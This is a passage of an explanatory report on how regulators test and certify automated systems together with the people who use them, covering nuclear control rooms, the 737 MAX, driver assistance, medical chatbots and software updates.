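| State of the plant | The simulator records pressures and water levels | The leaking generator never overfills |
| The crew's main task | Testers time the crew from the burst to isolation | No more than 25 minutes |
| Understanding | Testers pause the simulator and ask which generator is leaking | No pass mark, but a wrong answer prompts an investigation |
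| Workload | Operators rate their mental effort on a standard scale | No pass mark, but a high rating prompts an investigation |

The control room passes or fails on the plant and task measures. If a crew misses a limit on one of these measures, the company has to find and fix the cause before the NRC accepts the design. The other two measures help explain a poor result and can also show that a crew succeeded by luck.

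Companies can afford to test only a few crews, but timing them gives more information than counting passes. If four crews all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. But suppose they isolate the leak in 12, 14, 15 and 19 minutes, an average of 15 minutes with a standard deviation of about 2.9. If crew times follow a bell curve, the next crew has only about a 3% chance of taking more than 25 minutes. This estimate can be badly wrong, because a crew that misdiagnoses the leak may take far longer than any bell curve predicts.

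Simulator evidence can also change how many people a plant needs. In 2021 the NRC accepted the reactor company NuScale's plan for three operators to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room. The result applies to that control room and its automation, so another maker could not use it to justify a crew of three.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing also put pilots in a simulator before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, but left out much of what a real failure would involve. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose pointing too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted wrongly, pilots would feel the force on the control column, correct the tail with a switch on the column, and follow a known procedure for a runaway tail motor. On that basis, it graded the failure in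 normal flight as major, well below catastrophic.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tail as MCAS would, but had not reproduced a faulty sensor. A faulty sensor would also have set off speed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shakes the control column. Without these warnings, the crews in the simulator had a clear symptom and few distractions.

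Boeing assumed in its analysis that pilots would respond within about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, but with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the tail motor and completed their flight.

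Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots of the procedure. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew facing the same kind of failure switched off the motor, as the procedure required. The engines were still at take-off power, so the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to turn the backup wheel that adjusts the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

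Before the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once each time the nose rises too high, and never overpower the pilot's control column. Pilots had to practise handling the failure in a simulator. Regulators from four jurisdictions also tested the new training on airline pilots with different levels of experience.

During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Congress changed the certification process in December 2020. The FAA must now check at several milestones whether changes have made a system novel or unusual, according to a document from the manufacturers' association GAMA. Congress also ordered an expert review of assumptions about how pilots respond.

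GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) recommends three to five crews for each certification test, preferably airline pilots. Some pilots should have close to the minimum flying hours for the aircraft, and others more than 3,000. Nobody who helped design the equipment or write the scenario should take part, and the briefing should not hint at which failure is coming. If the test concerns only one pilot's reactions, the other can work with the testers and follow a script.

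These are sensible precautions, but five crews are still a small sample. If a failure confuses one crew in five, there is a 33% chance that all five test crews will handle it, and a 51% chance if only three crews are tested. Such tests usually reveal a design that confuses most people, and a careful observer may also learn from a crew that hesitates before passing. But they cannot show that a dangerous mistake is rare, so the aircraft must also survive a slow response from the crew.

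### Drivers who have to take over

Car owners get far less training than pilots, even when they have to supervise their cars' automation. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, estimated what different levels of automation require of a newly licensed European driver. They sorted these requirements into skills, rules and knowledge, following Rasmussen. Driving without automation required 128 skills, 254 rules and 65 kinds of knowledge-based behaviour, such as handling a skid. A Level 2 car, which steers and controls its speed while the driver watches, required fewer skills (114) and rules (250) but more kinds of knowledge-based behaviour (81).

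The car therefore took over some routine work, while the number of demands at the hardest level rose by a quarter. This fits Bainbridge's argument, but the totals are rough because Heikoop and colleagues gave every behaviour equal weight and, with little research available, relied partly on inference.

Drivers vary widely in how quickly they take over when a car asks them to. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with longer times for people holding a phone or tablet. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator without any emergency, takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 75 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than 700 metres in 25.7. Natasha Merat and colleagues found that after taking the wheel, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

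A standard based on the average driver would therefore leave many people without enough time. The UN rule for Level 3 lane-keeping systems normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over, after which the car must begin to stop by itself. Ten seconds would be enough for most of the drivers in these studies, and the automatic stop covers those who never respond. The rule works only when the car detects that it needs the driver to take over.

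At Level 2, drivers have to notice problems themselves, and they tend to become less attentive over time. IIHS and MIT gave 20 volunteers cars with driver assistance for a month. Drivers whose assistance included steering were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention at the end of the month as at the beginning. The sample was small, but the change matters for certification because a test during a driver's first hour with the car would have missed it.

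In 2019 Stephen Casner of NASA and Edwin Hutchins of the University of California San Diego proposed minimum knowledge standards for people who drive partly automated cars. Drivers should know which tasks each function performs, how to tell whether it is on, and what can disable it. For example, a mattress on the roof can block a camera, and mud can block a radar. They should also know that attention fades after 15 to 20 minutes, that people overestimate how well they can take over, and that they remain responsible for the car. Drivers should not switch on the automation when drowsy, because it gives them even less to do.

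Casner and Hutchins based the idea on aviation. Autopilots spread through the airline fleet in the 1980s and 1990s without much change in the crash rate. The rate fell later, as airlines taught pilots how automation affects people, and Casner and Hutchins credit the training with much of the improvement. The timing supports their view, but airlines were also installing better terrain warnings in those years, so the effect of training alone is uncertain.

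Teaching drivers what a car can do can correct false beliefs, and Casner and Hutchins cite experiments in which even simple advice had lasting effects. Teaching is less likely to keep drivers alert, and Casner and Hutchins concede that reminding drivers about the limits of their attention has not worked well. A licensing authority could add Casner and Hutchins's standards to its written test, but a driver who answers every question correctly may still look at a phone half an hour into a journey.

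The car can monitor the driver's eyes, warn the driver, and slow down if the driver doesn't respond. In 2024 IIHS rated such safeguards in 14 partly automated systems and judged 11 systems poor. A joint certificate could require these safeguards and tests of them with drivers who had already used the car for a month.

### Safety drivers and remote operators

Professional supervisors can stop paying attention too. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board identified her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one, removing someone who might have noticed that the driver was looking down.

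Many driverless cars now rely on human operators in remote centres. As of 2026 there is no internationally agreed licence for these operators, and the requirements depend on where they work and what they do. An operator who steers a car over a video link needs driving skills and a fast connection, while one who only advises a robotaxi on how to get round a blocked street needs to understand what its software can do.

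California has required companies that test driverless cars to train their remote operators and to certify that each holds the right class of driving licence. The companies design the training. Safety drivers must also have a good driving record and complete a course that includes recovering from hazardous situations. Germany is stricter about technical supervisors, who monitor approved driverless vehicles. They need a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driving licence and training on the vehicle.

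Other governments want to certify the company. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensing the operators of cars with nobody in charge on board. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for drones flying beyond their operator's sight. Companies would appoint and train the people who oversee flights, and those people would not need individual pilot certificates. This suits operations that rarely assign one person to one aircraft, but it removes the independent examiner who would notice if a company trained its staff badly.

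Even a well-qualified operator can have too many vehicles to look after. Suppose a company runs 1,000 taxis and each needs one minute of help every ten hours. On average, fewer than two operators are busy at any time, so a staff of 20 is normally more than enough. But if a power cut triggers a help request from every taxi within ten minutes, the same 20 people need 50 minutes to answer them all, and the last taxi waits about 40 minutes.

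Cummings's example of the San Francisco power cut shows that this can happen. An authority could test for it much as the NRC tests a control room, by sending simulated requests to a team the size of the one actually on duty. The company might pass if no taxi blocked a road for more than two minutes. If it failed, it could hire more people or program its cars to pull over without help.

### Software as a member of the crew

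EASA is preparing for systems that share decisions with pilots. In a 2024 concept paper, the agency divides what it calls human-AI teaming into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps with the pilot's own goal, and tasks are divided beforehand. In collaboration, the pilot and the system pursue a shared goal and can reassign tasks as the situation changes.

If a passenger falls ill, for example, a cooperating system might list the nearest suitable airports when the pilot asks. A collaborating system might point out that fog is forming at the pilot's chosen airport, suggest another and explain why. The pilot could then reply that the second airport has no hospital nearby. EASA wants collaborating systems to support a shared understanding of the situation. They must explain themselves in enough detail for the moment without overloading a busy pilot. The agency's proposed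 AI rules cover both AI that assists people and AI that teams with them.

The difficulty is deciding when a team of people and a machine is good enough. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed existing research and found that researchers most often measured users' perceptions, such as how much they trusted the system. Researchers also had no agreed term for human-AI interaction, and used some terms in several senses.

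Trust ratings could easily give a wrong result. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 95 are right. The pilots correct two of the five mistakes but replace six good recommendations with bad decisions. The team gets 91 decisions right, four fewer than the system alone, and the pilots may still report that they worked well with it. A certification test should therefore include some wrong recommendations and compare the team's results with those of the pilots alone and the system alone. If the team does worse than the system alone, the pilots might need better explanations or more training before the authority approves the system.

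### Robots that touch people

Engineers turned interaction with people into a measurable requirement for factory robots. These robots used to work behind fences. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published contact limits for robots that share a workspace with people, and in 2025 it added them to its main standard for robot installations. The limits draw on experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a device against 29 places on the bodies of 100 adult volunteers until the pressure began to hurt.

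For the hand and the chest, the limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, if the robot traps the person. It is twice as high for a brief knock from which the person can move away. Engineers can convert this into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring. The fastest permitted speed is

v = F ÷ √(kμ),

where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the masses of the robot and the body part according to 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂.

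The standard's model treats a hand as 0.6 kg with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. For a robot arm with an effective moving mass of 12 kg, this gives a reduced mass μ of 0.57 kg and a top speed of 1.35 metres per second. For a chest of 40 kg and 25,000 newtons per metre, μ is 9.2 kg and the top speed is 0.58 metres per second. The chest's limit is lower, even though the chest is softer, because its greater mass makes it recoil less when the arm hits it.

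The robot must also meet limits on pressure, because a sharp edge can injure someone with very little force. A force of 140 newtons on a quarter of a square centimetre produces 560 newtons per square centimetre, well above the limit for any part of the hand. Inspectors can check both force and pressure by driving the robot into an instrument with springs and padding that imitate the body.

This requirement is much easier to test than a pilot's response to an alarm, because the stiffness of a person's hand doesn't depend on training or boredom. But it covers only what happens on contact, and a push that causes no pain could still make a frail patient fall. The limits themselves may not suit children or frail patients, because the volunteers were healthy adults.

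### People whom nobody can train

Joint certification depends on an employer being able to select, train and check the people involved. A driverless vehicle also meets bystanders, such as pedestrians and the lorry driver who expected a shuttle to back up, and nobody can train them all. San Francisco's fire chief reported in 2023 that driverless cars had interfered with emergency crews in 55 incidents that year. The city can train its firefighters to deal with a stopped robotaxi.

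An authority can still include untrained people in its tests. Aircraft makers invite pilots who represent their future users, and the maker of a delivery robot could likewise invite a range of pedestrians, including wheelchair users and people with poor sight. If they misunderstood what the robot was about to do, the maker would have to change the robot. Such a test certifies only the machine, because the pedestrians have no duty to learn how it works.

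Joint certification is harder once the supervisor is removed. A remote operator can help a taxi that has stopped at a blocked street, but cannot react in the half-second after a child steps off the kerb. The car makes that decision alone, so the authority has to rely on evidence about the car alone. A joint certificate could still cover remote support for slower decisions, including how many operators are on duty, how quickly they answer, and whether a firefighter can reach one by phone.

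## What a passed test says about later work with people

An authority that licenses a machine because it passed a test expects it to do as well among ordinary people as it did in front of the examiner. It also expects every copy, and every later software version, to perform like the one tested. Authorities have long assumed that people who pass a test will do the job well, and researchers have followed licence holders to find out whether they do.

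### Driving tests and later crashes

The ordinary road test is not very consistent. In the 1990s, the British researchers Baughan and Simpson had 366 learners take the driving test twice within a short time, and only about 64% got the same result both times. If results were pure luck and 45% of learners passed each time, the two results would still match about 51% of the time (0.45² + 0.55²). The test does better than luck, but a result that changes so easily cannot predict years of driving very well.

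Hazard perception tests have a better record. The candidate watches film of a road and responds when a danger starts to develop. Britain added such a test in 2002. In a large survey of new drivers, those who had taken it reported about 11% fewer crashes in their first year, counting only crashes on public roads, above manoeuvring speed, for which the driver accepted some blame. In Queensland, Australia, Mark Horswill and colleagues found that drivers who failed a similar test were 25% more likely than those who passed to crash in the following year. The effects are real, but most drivers who fail do not crash that year, and some who pass do.

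New drivers also keep learning after the road test. In Nova Scotia, their crash rate fell by about 40% over the first seven months. The authority counts on this improvement when it licenses them, but it can't expect the same from software that is frozen.

Graduated licences clearly help the youngest drivers. A 2011 Cochrane review found that crashes among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15% in the first year after a state or province introduced them. In the same year, Scott Masten and colleagues compared American states and found that the strictest schemes were associated with a 26% lower rate of fatal crashes at age 16, but a 12% higher rate at 18. They found no clear difference across ages 16 to 19 combined. Some teenagers may wait until 18, when the restrictions no longer apply, and then start driving with little practice.

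At least part of the benefit thus comes from keeping beginners away from danger. An authority that confines a robotaxi to quiet streets can expect fewer crashes for the same reason, so it should not treat a low crash count as evidence that the car is ready for busier streets.

### What professional examinations predict

Researchers have followed up medical examinations more thoroughly than most other tests. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues tracked 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec for up to 12 years after a national examination of clinical skills. A communication score two standard deviations lower was associated with 38% more complaints that the authorities upheld for action. In Pennsylvania, John Norcini and colleagues studied about 61,000 hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure in which the doctors had trained abroad. A licensing examination score 20 points higher, roughly one standard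 deviation, was associated with a death rate about 4% lower in relative terms.

Such studies probably understate how well examination scores predict later performance, because researchers can't follow the patients of candidates who never qualified. Suppose scores and later performance have a correlation of 0.5 among all candidates, and only the top half pass. Among those who pass, the correlation falls to about 0.33 because their scores vary less. The Queensland researchers largely avoided this problem because drivers there took the hazard test to move up to a less restricted licence, so those who failed were still driving.

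Doctors, like pilots, need training and experience as well as a passing score to qualify (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, 2025). A medical graduate who passes has usually spent years questioning patients under supervision, so knowledge and skill with patients tend to go together in doctors, and an examination of one gives some evidence of the other. A language model can learn the medicine from text without ever seeing a patient. The Canadian and Pennsylvanian results therefore give no reason to expect a model with a doctor's score to have a similar rate of complaints or patient deaths.

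### Proposals to license clinical AI

Some reformers want to license medical software as a practitioner. In 2025 Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar and colleagues proposed this in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, arguing that language models do too many different things for rules that approve a device for one stated use. They would borrow from state licensing of clinicians, including examination, supervised practice, a defined scope of work and continuing oversight. A bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it.

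Utah went further and started an official trial, announced in January 2026, in which a system from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. The trial covers about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions and excludes painkillers that can be abused, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. The system may not start a patient on a new drug. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system handles that class alone.

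This combines a limited scope with supervised practice, as Bressman and colleagues suggest, but 250 cases are not many. If the doctors find no serious mistake in any of them, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, which would mean 1,200 serious mistakes in 100,000 renewals.

Doctronic had also given the state a comparison with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. That agreement is strong, but planning urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. A renewal usually goes wrong because something has changed since the last one, such as a pregnancy or a second drug from another doctor. The system has to learn about the change from a patient who may not think it worth mentioning.

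### The model alone and the model with people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how well ordinary people can use a model's medical knowledge. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The five choices ran from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

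The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and randomly assigned them to four groups. In three groups, people used a language model. 340 people had GPT-4o, 343 had Llama 3, and 314 had Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The remaining 301 people could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each person played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action, and listed the medical conditions behind the choice. The study continued until each group had produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

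| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

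Participants who used the models chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the model users. At that ratio, if a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

The table shows that knowledge was lost at two points. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but in only about two-thirds of conversations when a participant described the symptoms. Many participants had left something out. Of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more.

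The rest was lost between the model's answer and the participant's. When a model had named a relevant condition, only about half the participants listed one. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants did only slightly better when choosing among them, and their final lists were right 38.7% of the time.

Some of the models' answers were inconsistent too. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to get emergency care. An examiner who happened to type the second description would have passed the model.

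The fall from 95% to under 35% probably exaggerates the problem. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and anyone who lists more has a better chance of including a right one. Comparing the choice of a course of action is fairer because everyone had to pick exactly one. There, the models alone scored 56.3% on average, and participants using them scored less than 44.2%. That gap is smaller, but participants using the models still did not do measurably better than those using a search engine.

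The more troubling result for an authority is that ordinary tests did not predict how poorly people would do with the models. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from a standard set based on medical licensing examinations. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of about 60%, but their score on a topic was largely unrelated to how well people using them did on that topic. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

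The researchers then replaced the participants with a second language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did much better than real ones, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results varied less. More importantly, their success rate in a scenario was unrelated to real people's success rate in it. Michigan's test also surrounds the machine with simulated people, but its researchers tuned the simulated drivers to real crash records. A maker who wants to use simulated patients as evidence would first have to show that they leave out the same information real patients do.

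The study has limits. None of the participants was actually ill, and a frightened person might describe a headache in more or less detail than they did. The participants earned £2.25 each and had little reason to persist. All the conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models are now old.

### Newer models, and trained users

Later studies have tested newer models, but mostly without people. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users add their health records, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. Ramaswamy and colleagues soon reported that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, typically by advising the patient to seek care within a day or two. In borderline cases, the odds that its recommendation changed were about 12 times higher when a relative played down the symptoms, and most of the changes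 were towards less urgent care.

In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that Ramaswamy and colleagues' test forced the system to choose A, B, C or D and stopped it from asking questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. They ran 17 scenarios on five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in that format and as messages such as a patient might write, and concluded that the format was to blame. If they are right, the original score was too low, but a score that depends so much on the answer format is a poor guide to later work with people, whether it is high or low. The researchers also wrote the patient-style messages themselves, so their study did not test what happens when patients forget a symptom or ignore the advice.

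Newer versions do not always score higher, even on the same test. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o placed 42.0% of 112 cases at the right level of urgency, GPT-5 placed 45.5%, and GPT-5.4 placed 42.9%. All three recognised all 28 emergencies, and their mistakes tended to be treating milder cases as too urgent. This is safer than underestimating urgency, unless it sends so many people to emergency departments that they fill up. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported the opposite error, which suggests that a triage score for one kind of illness may not hold for another.

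*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical tests of LLMs begin after the hard part, because someone has already organized the patient's account. It proposes scoring whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, and writes a usable note for the clinician who takes over. Such a test would be closer to an actual consultation, but it would still need real patients, or at least members of the public, to establish whether people answer the model's questions.

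The same model can do much better with different users. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on almost 40,000 visits in which some clinicians had help from GPT-4o, one of the models in the British study. Reviewing doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had it. The software read the clinician's notes and raised warnings unprompted, so it depended less on what the clinician thought to ask. Clinicians ignored many warnings until Penda coached them. Both organisations had an interest in a good result, and patients did not recover measurably better. Still, the contrast with the British study suggests that a licence for such a model should specify who will use it and through what kind of software.

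### Three Tesla Model 3s

A test result also has to apply to every copy of the system, not just the one tested. Type certification depends on this, and in arguing for thorough software testing, Lohn assumed that every copy has the same faults. Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, checked how far that assumption holds for cars that an ordinary buyer would consider identical.

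Researchers rented three 2018 Model 3s from private owners in North Carolina in March 2020. One person drove all three in daylight and ran each of four tests ten times per car. One test took place on a motorway and three on a closed track. The cars' driver assistance requires a person to supervise it, so the driver acted like someone who had stopped paying attention. The table gives the share of attempts in which the car did something that could have led to a crash with a distracted driver. For the motorway test, each stretch of hands-free driving counts as an attempt.

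| Test | What the car should have done | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway at 70 mph | Kept its lane and prompted the driver | 2% | 35% | 5% |
| Lane shift at mock roadworks, 25 mph | Steered round a row of cones | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Slow drift towards the road edge, 35 mph | Warned the driver or steered back | 30% | 60% | 63% |
| Sharp bends without lane markings, 35 mph | Warned the driver, then stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

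Car 2 would have hit the cones every time. On the motorway it swung from side to side in its lane and repeatedly ran onto the rumble strip. An examiner who had tested only Car 1 at the roadworks would have recorded ten successes in ten runs, and a hundred more runs with Car 1 would have added no information about Car 2. Because each car either always avoided the cones or never did, the 30 runs amount to a sample of three. With one failure among three cars, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such cars that would fail runs from under 1% to about 91%.

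Individual cars were also inconsistent. In half the valid drift tests, the driver got neither a warning nor a correction. The difference between the cars on this test could easily be due to chance. On the bends, Car 2 started from the same place at the same speed each time, but its first request for help came anywhere from 43 to 1,255 feet into the curve, a difference of about 24 seconds. These runs do not count as unsafe in the table because the car stayed on the track and stopped by itself each time.

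All three cars handled the extreme bends but did badly at detecting a gentle drift on a straight road. An examiner who watched a teenager take those bends would assume that he or she could keep to a straight lane. Bauchwitz and Cummings warn that tasks that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for a machine. This undermines any examination that uses a few difficult tasks to infer competence at easier ones.

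The study can't show that copies of the same product differ, because the cars were not quite the same product. They ran three versions of Tesla's software, and the report's text and appendix disagree about which car had which. Car 2 also had a newer computer and four-wheel drive. Its latest update had arrived the evening before its tests began, and its owner had noticed similar trouble after fast charging. Bauchwitz and Cummings acknowledge all this but reply that the differences matter whatever caused them, since nobody who certifies a model accounts for variation between individual cars.

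The reply is fair but incomplete, because the remedy depends on the cause. If worn or badly aligned cameras were the cause, an authority would need to test a sample of cars and inspect them as they age. If the software or the new computer was the cause, it would need to treat each combination of software and computer as a separate design. Running every software version on the same car, and the same version on several cars, would distinguish between the two causes.

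A later study found more stability in a simpler function. For *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates*, Harrington and Nagarajan (2025) drove five Model 3s at stationary vehicles and dummy cars 148 times over four calendar years, at speeds from 35 to 80 mph. The collision warnings stayed consistent across all the software versions, even though Tesla switched from a mixture of radar and cameras to cameras alone during the study. The two studies don't contradict each other, because warning of a stopped car straight ahead is a narrower task than steering through roadworks. Together they suggest that an authority should measure how much results vary for each function separately.

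### What an update changes

An engineer who replaces one line of conventional code can often work out which requirements the change affects and repeat only the tests for those requirements. But retraining a learned component can change its internal numbers throughout, so an attempt to improve one answer may also change unrelated ones.

An update can improve a system's overall score and still introduce new errors. Suppose version 1 of a sign reader misreads 100 of 10,000 test images, and version 2 misreads 80. The maker reports 20% fewer errors. But version 2 may have corrected 70 old mistakes while making 50 new ones on signs version 1 read correctly. If the new mistakes include misreading temporary speed limits at roadworks, the car has become more dangerous there, and the evidence from version 1 no longer applies. Makers can catch some of these cases by running both versions on the same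 images and examining every answer that got worse.

New versions sometimes do worse on average, too. On the clinical test in *LiveClin* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The developers had presumably improved the newer models at other tasks.

Even an update that makes a machine more accurate can mislead the people who work with it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed this in 2019 with volunteers who had to decide when to accept a program's recommendations. The volunteers learned where the program tended to be wrong. When the researchers substituted a more accurate version that made mistakes in different cases, the volunteers trusted it in the wrong cases, and the joint results of person and program could get worse. An overnight update could similarly mislead a remote operator who has learned that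 a taxi hesitates at roundabouts.

Most standards for automated driving offer little guidance on updating a system that has already been certified. In *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, Kusnirakova and Buhnova (2023) reviewed recent international standards and found only seven documents that deal with such updates. These, which include UL 4600, typically call for the maker to document the change, test it thoroughly and monitor it on the road, but not to repeat the whole certification. Under the others, it is unclear whether a certificate remains valid after the maker teaches a car to recognise a new traffic sign.

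### A machine that checks its own limits

The machine and its surroundings also change without any update. Brakes wear, lenses get dirty and cities dig up streets. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the machine keep checking whether it is still within the limits that applied when an authority certified it. The paper calls this self-certification, although the machine only detects when its existing approval may no longer cover what it is doing and does not approve itself. The term is unrelated to the carmaker's declaration of the same name.

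To monitor itself after approval, a machine needs two descriptions. A "safety model", which engineers extract from the safety case, contains the assumptions and limits on which the approval depends. A "self model" describes the machine's parts and how each should behave. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a sensor that should send 20 readings a second. If the rate drops to ten, the machine can classify the sensor as faulty, stop relying on it, change its plans or call an operator.

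The delivery robot with the invented safety case could check its brakes in the same way. It was approved on the assumption that it slows at 1.5 m/s² and detects people at four metres. Suppose that wear reduces its braking to 1.2 m/s², which the robot can measure whenever it stops. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, it would now have to detect people 4.5 metres away, according to the same stopping calculation as before, which is beyond the four metres assumed. It could limit its speed to 1.3 metres per second, which brings the distance back under four metres, and request a repair.

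This works well for limits that the machine can measure. A sensor that sends the wrong data at the right rate is harder to catch, as Fisher and colleagues point out, although the machine may detect that the data look abnormal. A child whom both detectors miss is harder still, because nothing in the robot's data marks the moment as unusual. Engineers can add software that estimates how far a scene differs from the training images, but that software is usually a learned component too, and somebody has to establish its error rate. It also wouldn't help much with a medical chatbot whose approval might depend on patients describing all their main symptoms, because the chatbot can only ask about what a patient has left out and cannot measure it.

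### Changes approved in advance

The FDA can approve certain updates to medical devices before the maker has written them. Ordinarily, a maker needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to accept a "predetermined change control plan" instead, and the FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

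A plan has three parts. The maker describes the specific changes it intends to make. It sets out a protocol for each one, covering the data it will use, how it will retrain the software, what tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform users. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can release any update that follows it without applying again. An update that fails its tests or goes beyond the plan needs the normal review.

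Suppose the maker of software that checks retinal photographs wants to add a second type of camera and retrain on new images each year. The plan for these changes might require every new version to detect at least 85% of patients with disease in a fresh sample. The maker could not use the plan to extend the software to glaucoma or to let patients use it at home with a phone, because the original evidence covers neither.

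The agency has to examine the planned tests as carefully as a finished product, because it won't see the results before release. Even with a sample of 200 patients with disease, a version with a true detection rate of only 84% would have a nearly 40% chance of scoring 85% or better. A maker who tried three such versions, each on a new sample, would have about a three-in-four chance of getting at least one through. The plan therefore has to fix the sample size and limit the number of attempts, and it should include tests with users wherever a change alters what they see.

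A similar plan for a robotaxi might allow new maps and better recognition of road signs within the approved districts, but require a new application for motorways. This plan would be harder to write, because a camera update for signs can also affect how the car recognises cyclists. The maker would have to repeat the tests for everything that depends on the camera.

### A study that could settle the dispute

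None of this evidence shows how well a test of a system predicts its later record. Researchers could find out by testing several systems, publishing the scores and predictions before release, and then comparing them with the rate of harmful incidents in service. The predictions need to be published first because anyone who has already seen a crash record can always find a test that would have predicted it.

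The number of systems is the main obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r between score and incident rate, at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers need about

n = 3 + (2.8 ÷ artanh r)²

systems. That comes to roughly ten if r is 0.8, which would be an extraordinarily good test, and 20 if it is 0.6. Each system also needs enough service to reveal its incident rate. At Waymo's rate of about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, measuring the rate to within 40% takes around 36 million miles, or some 700 million for 20 systems. No such group of robotaxi fleets exists yet. Successive software versions from one company could make up the numbers, but they might be too alike for the scores to separate them.

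Researchers could get an answer sooner by studying medical chatbots. They could test 10 to 20 models, each with a written exam, a conversation with simulated patients and a trial with a few hundred members of the public. They would then randomly assign consenting users to the models and track what happened to them through hospital records. If one consultation in 1,000 led to a missed emergency, 100,000 consultations per model would include about 100 missed emergencies, enough to measure each model's rate to within 20%.

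The researchers would also have to include some systems with poor scores, because comparing only good ones would understate what the test can detect. A chatbot that failed the test should not advise patients alone, but a nurse could check its advice before the patient saw it, and the researchers could count the dangerous mistakes the nurse stopped. A safety driver would do the same job in a self-driving car.

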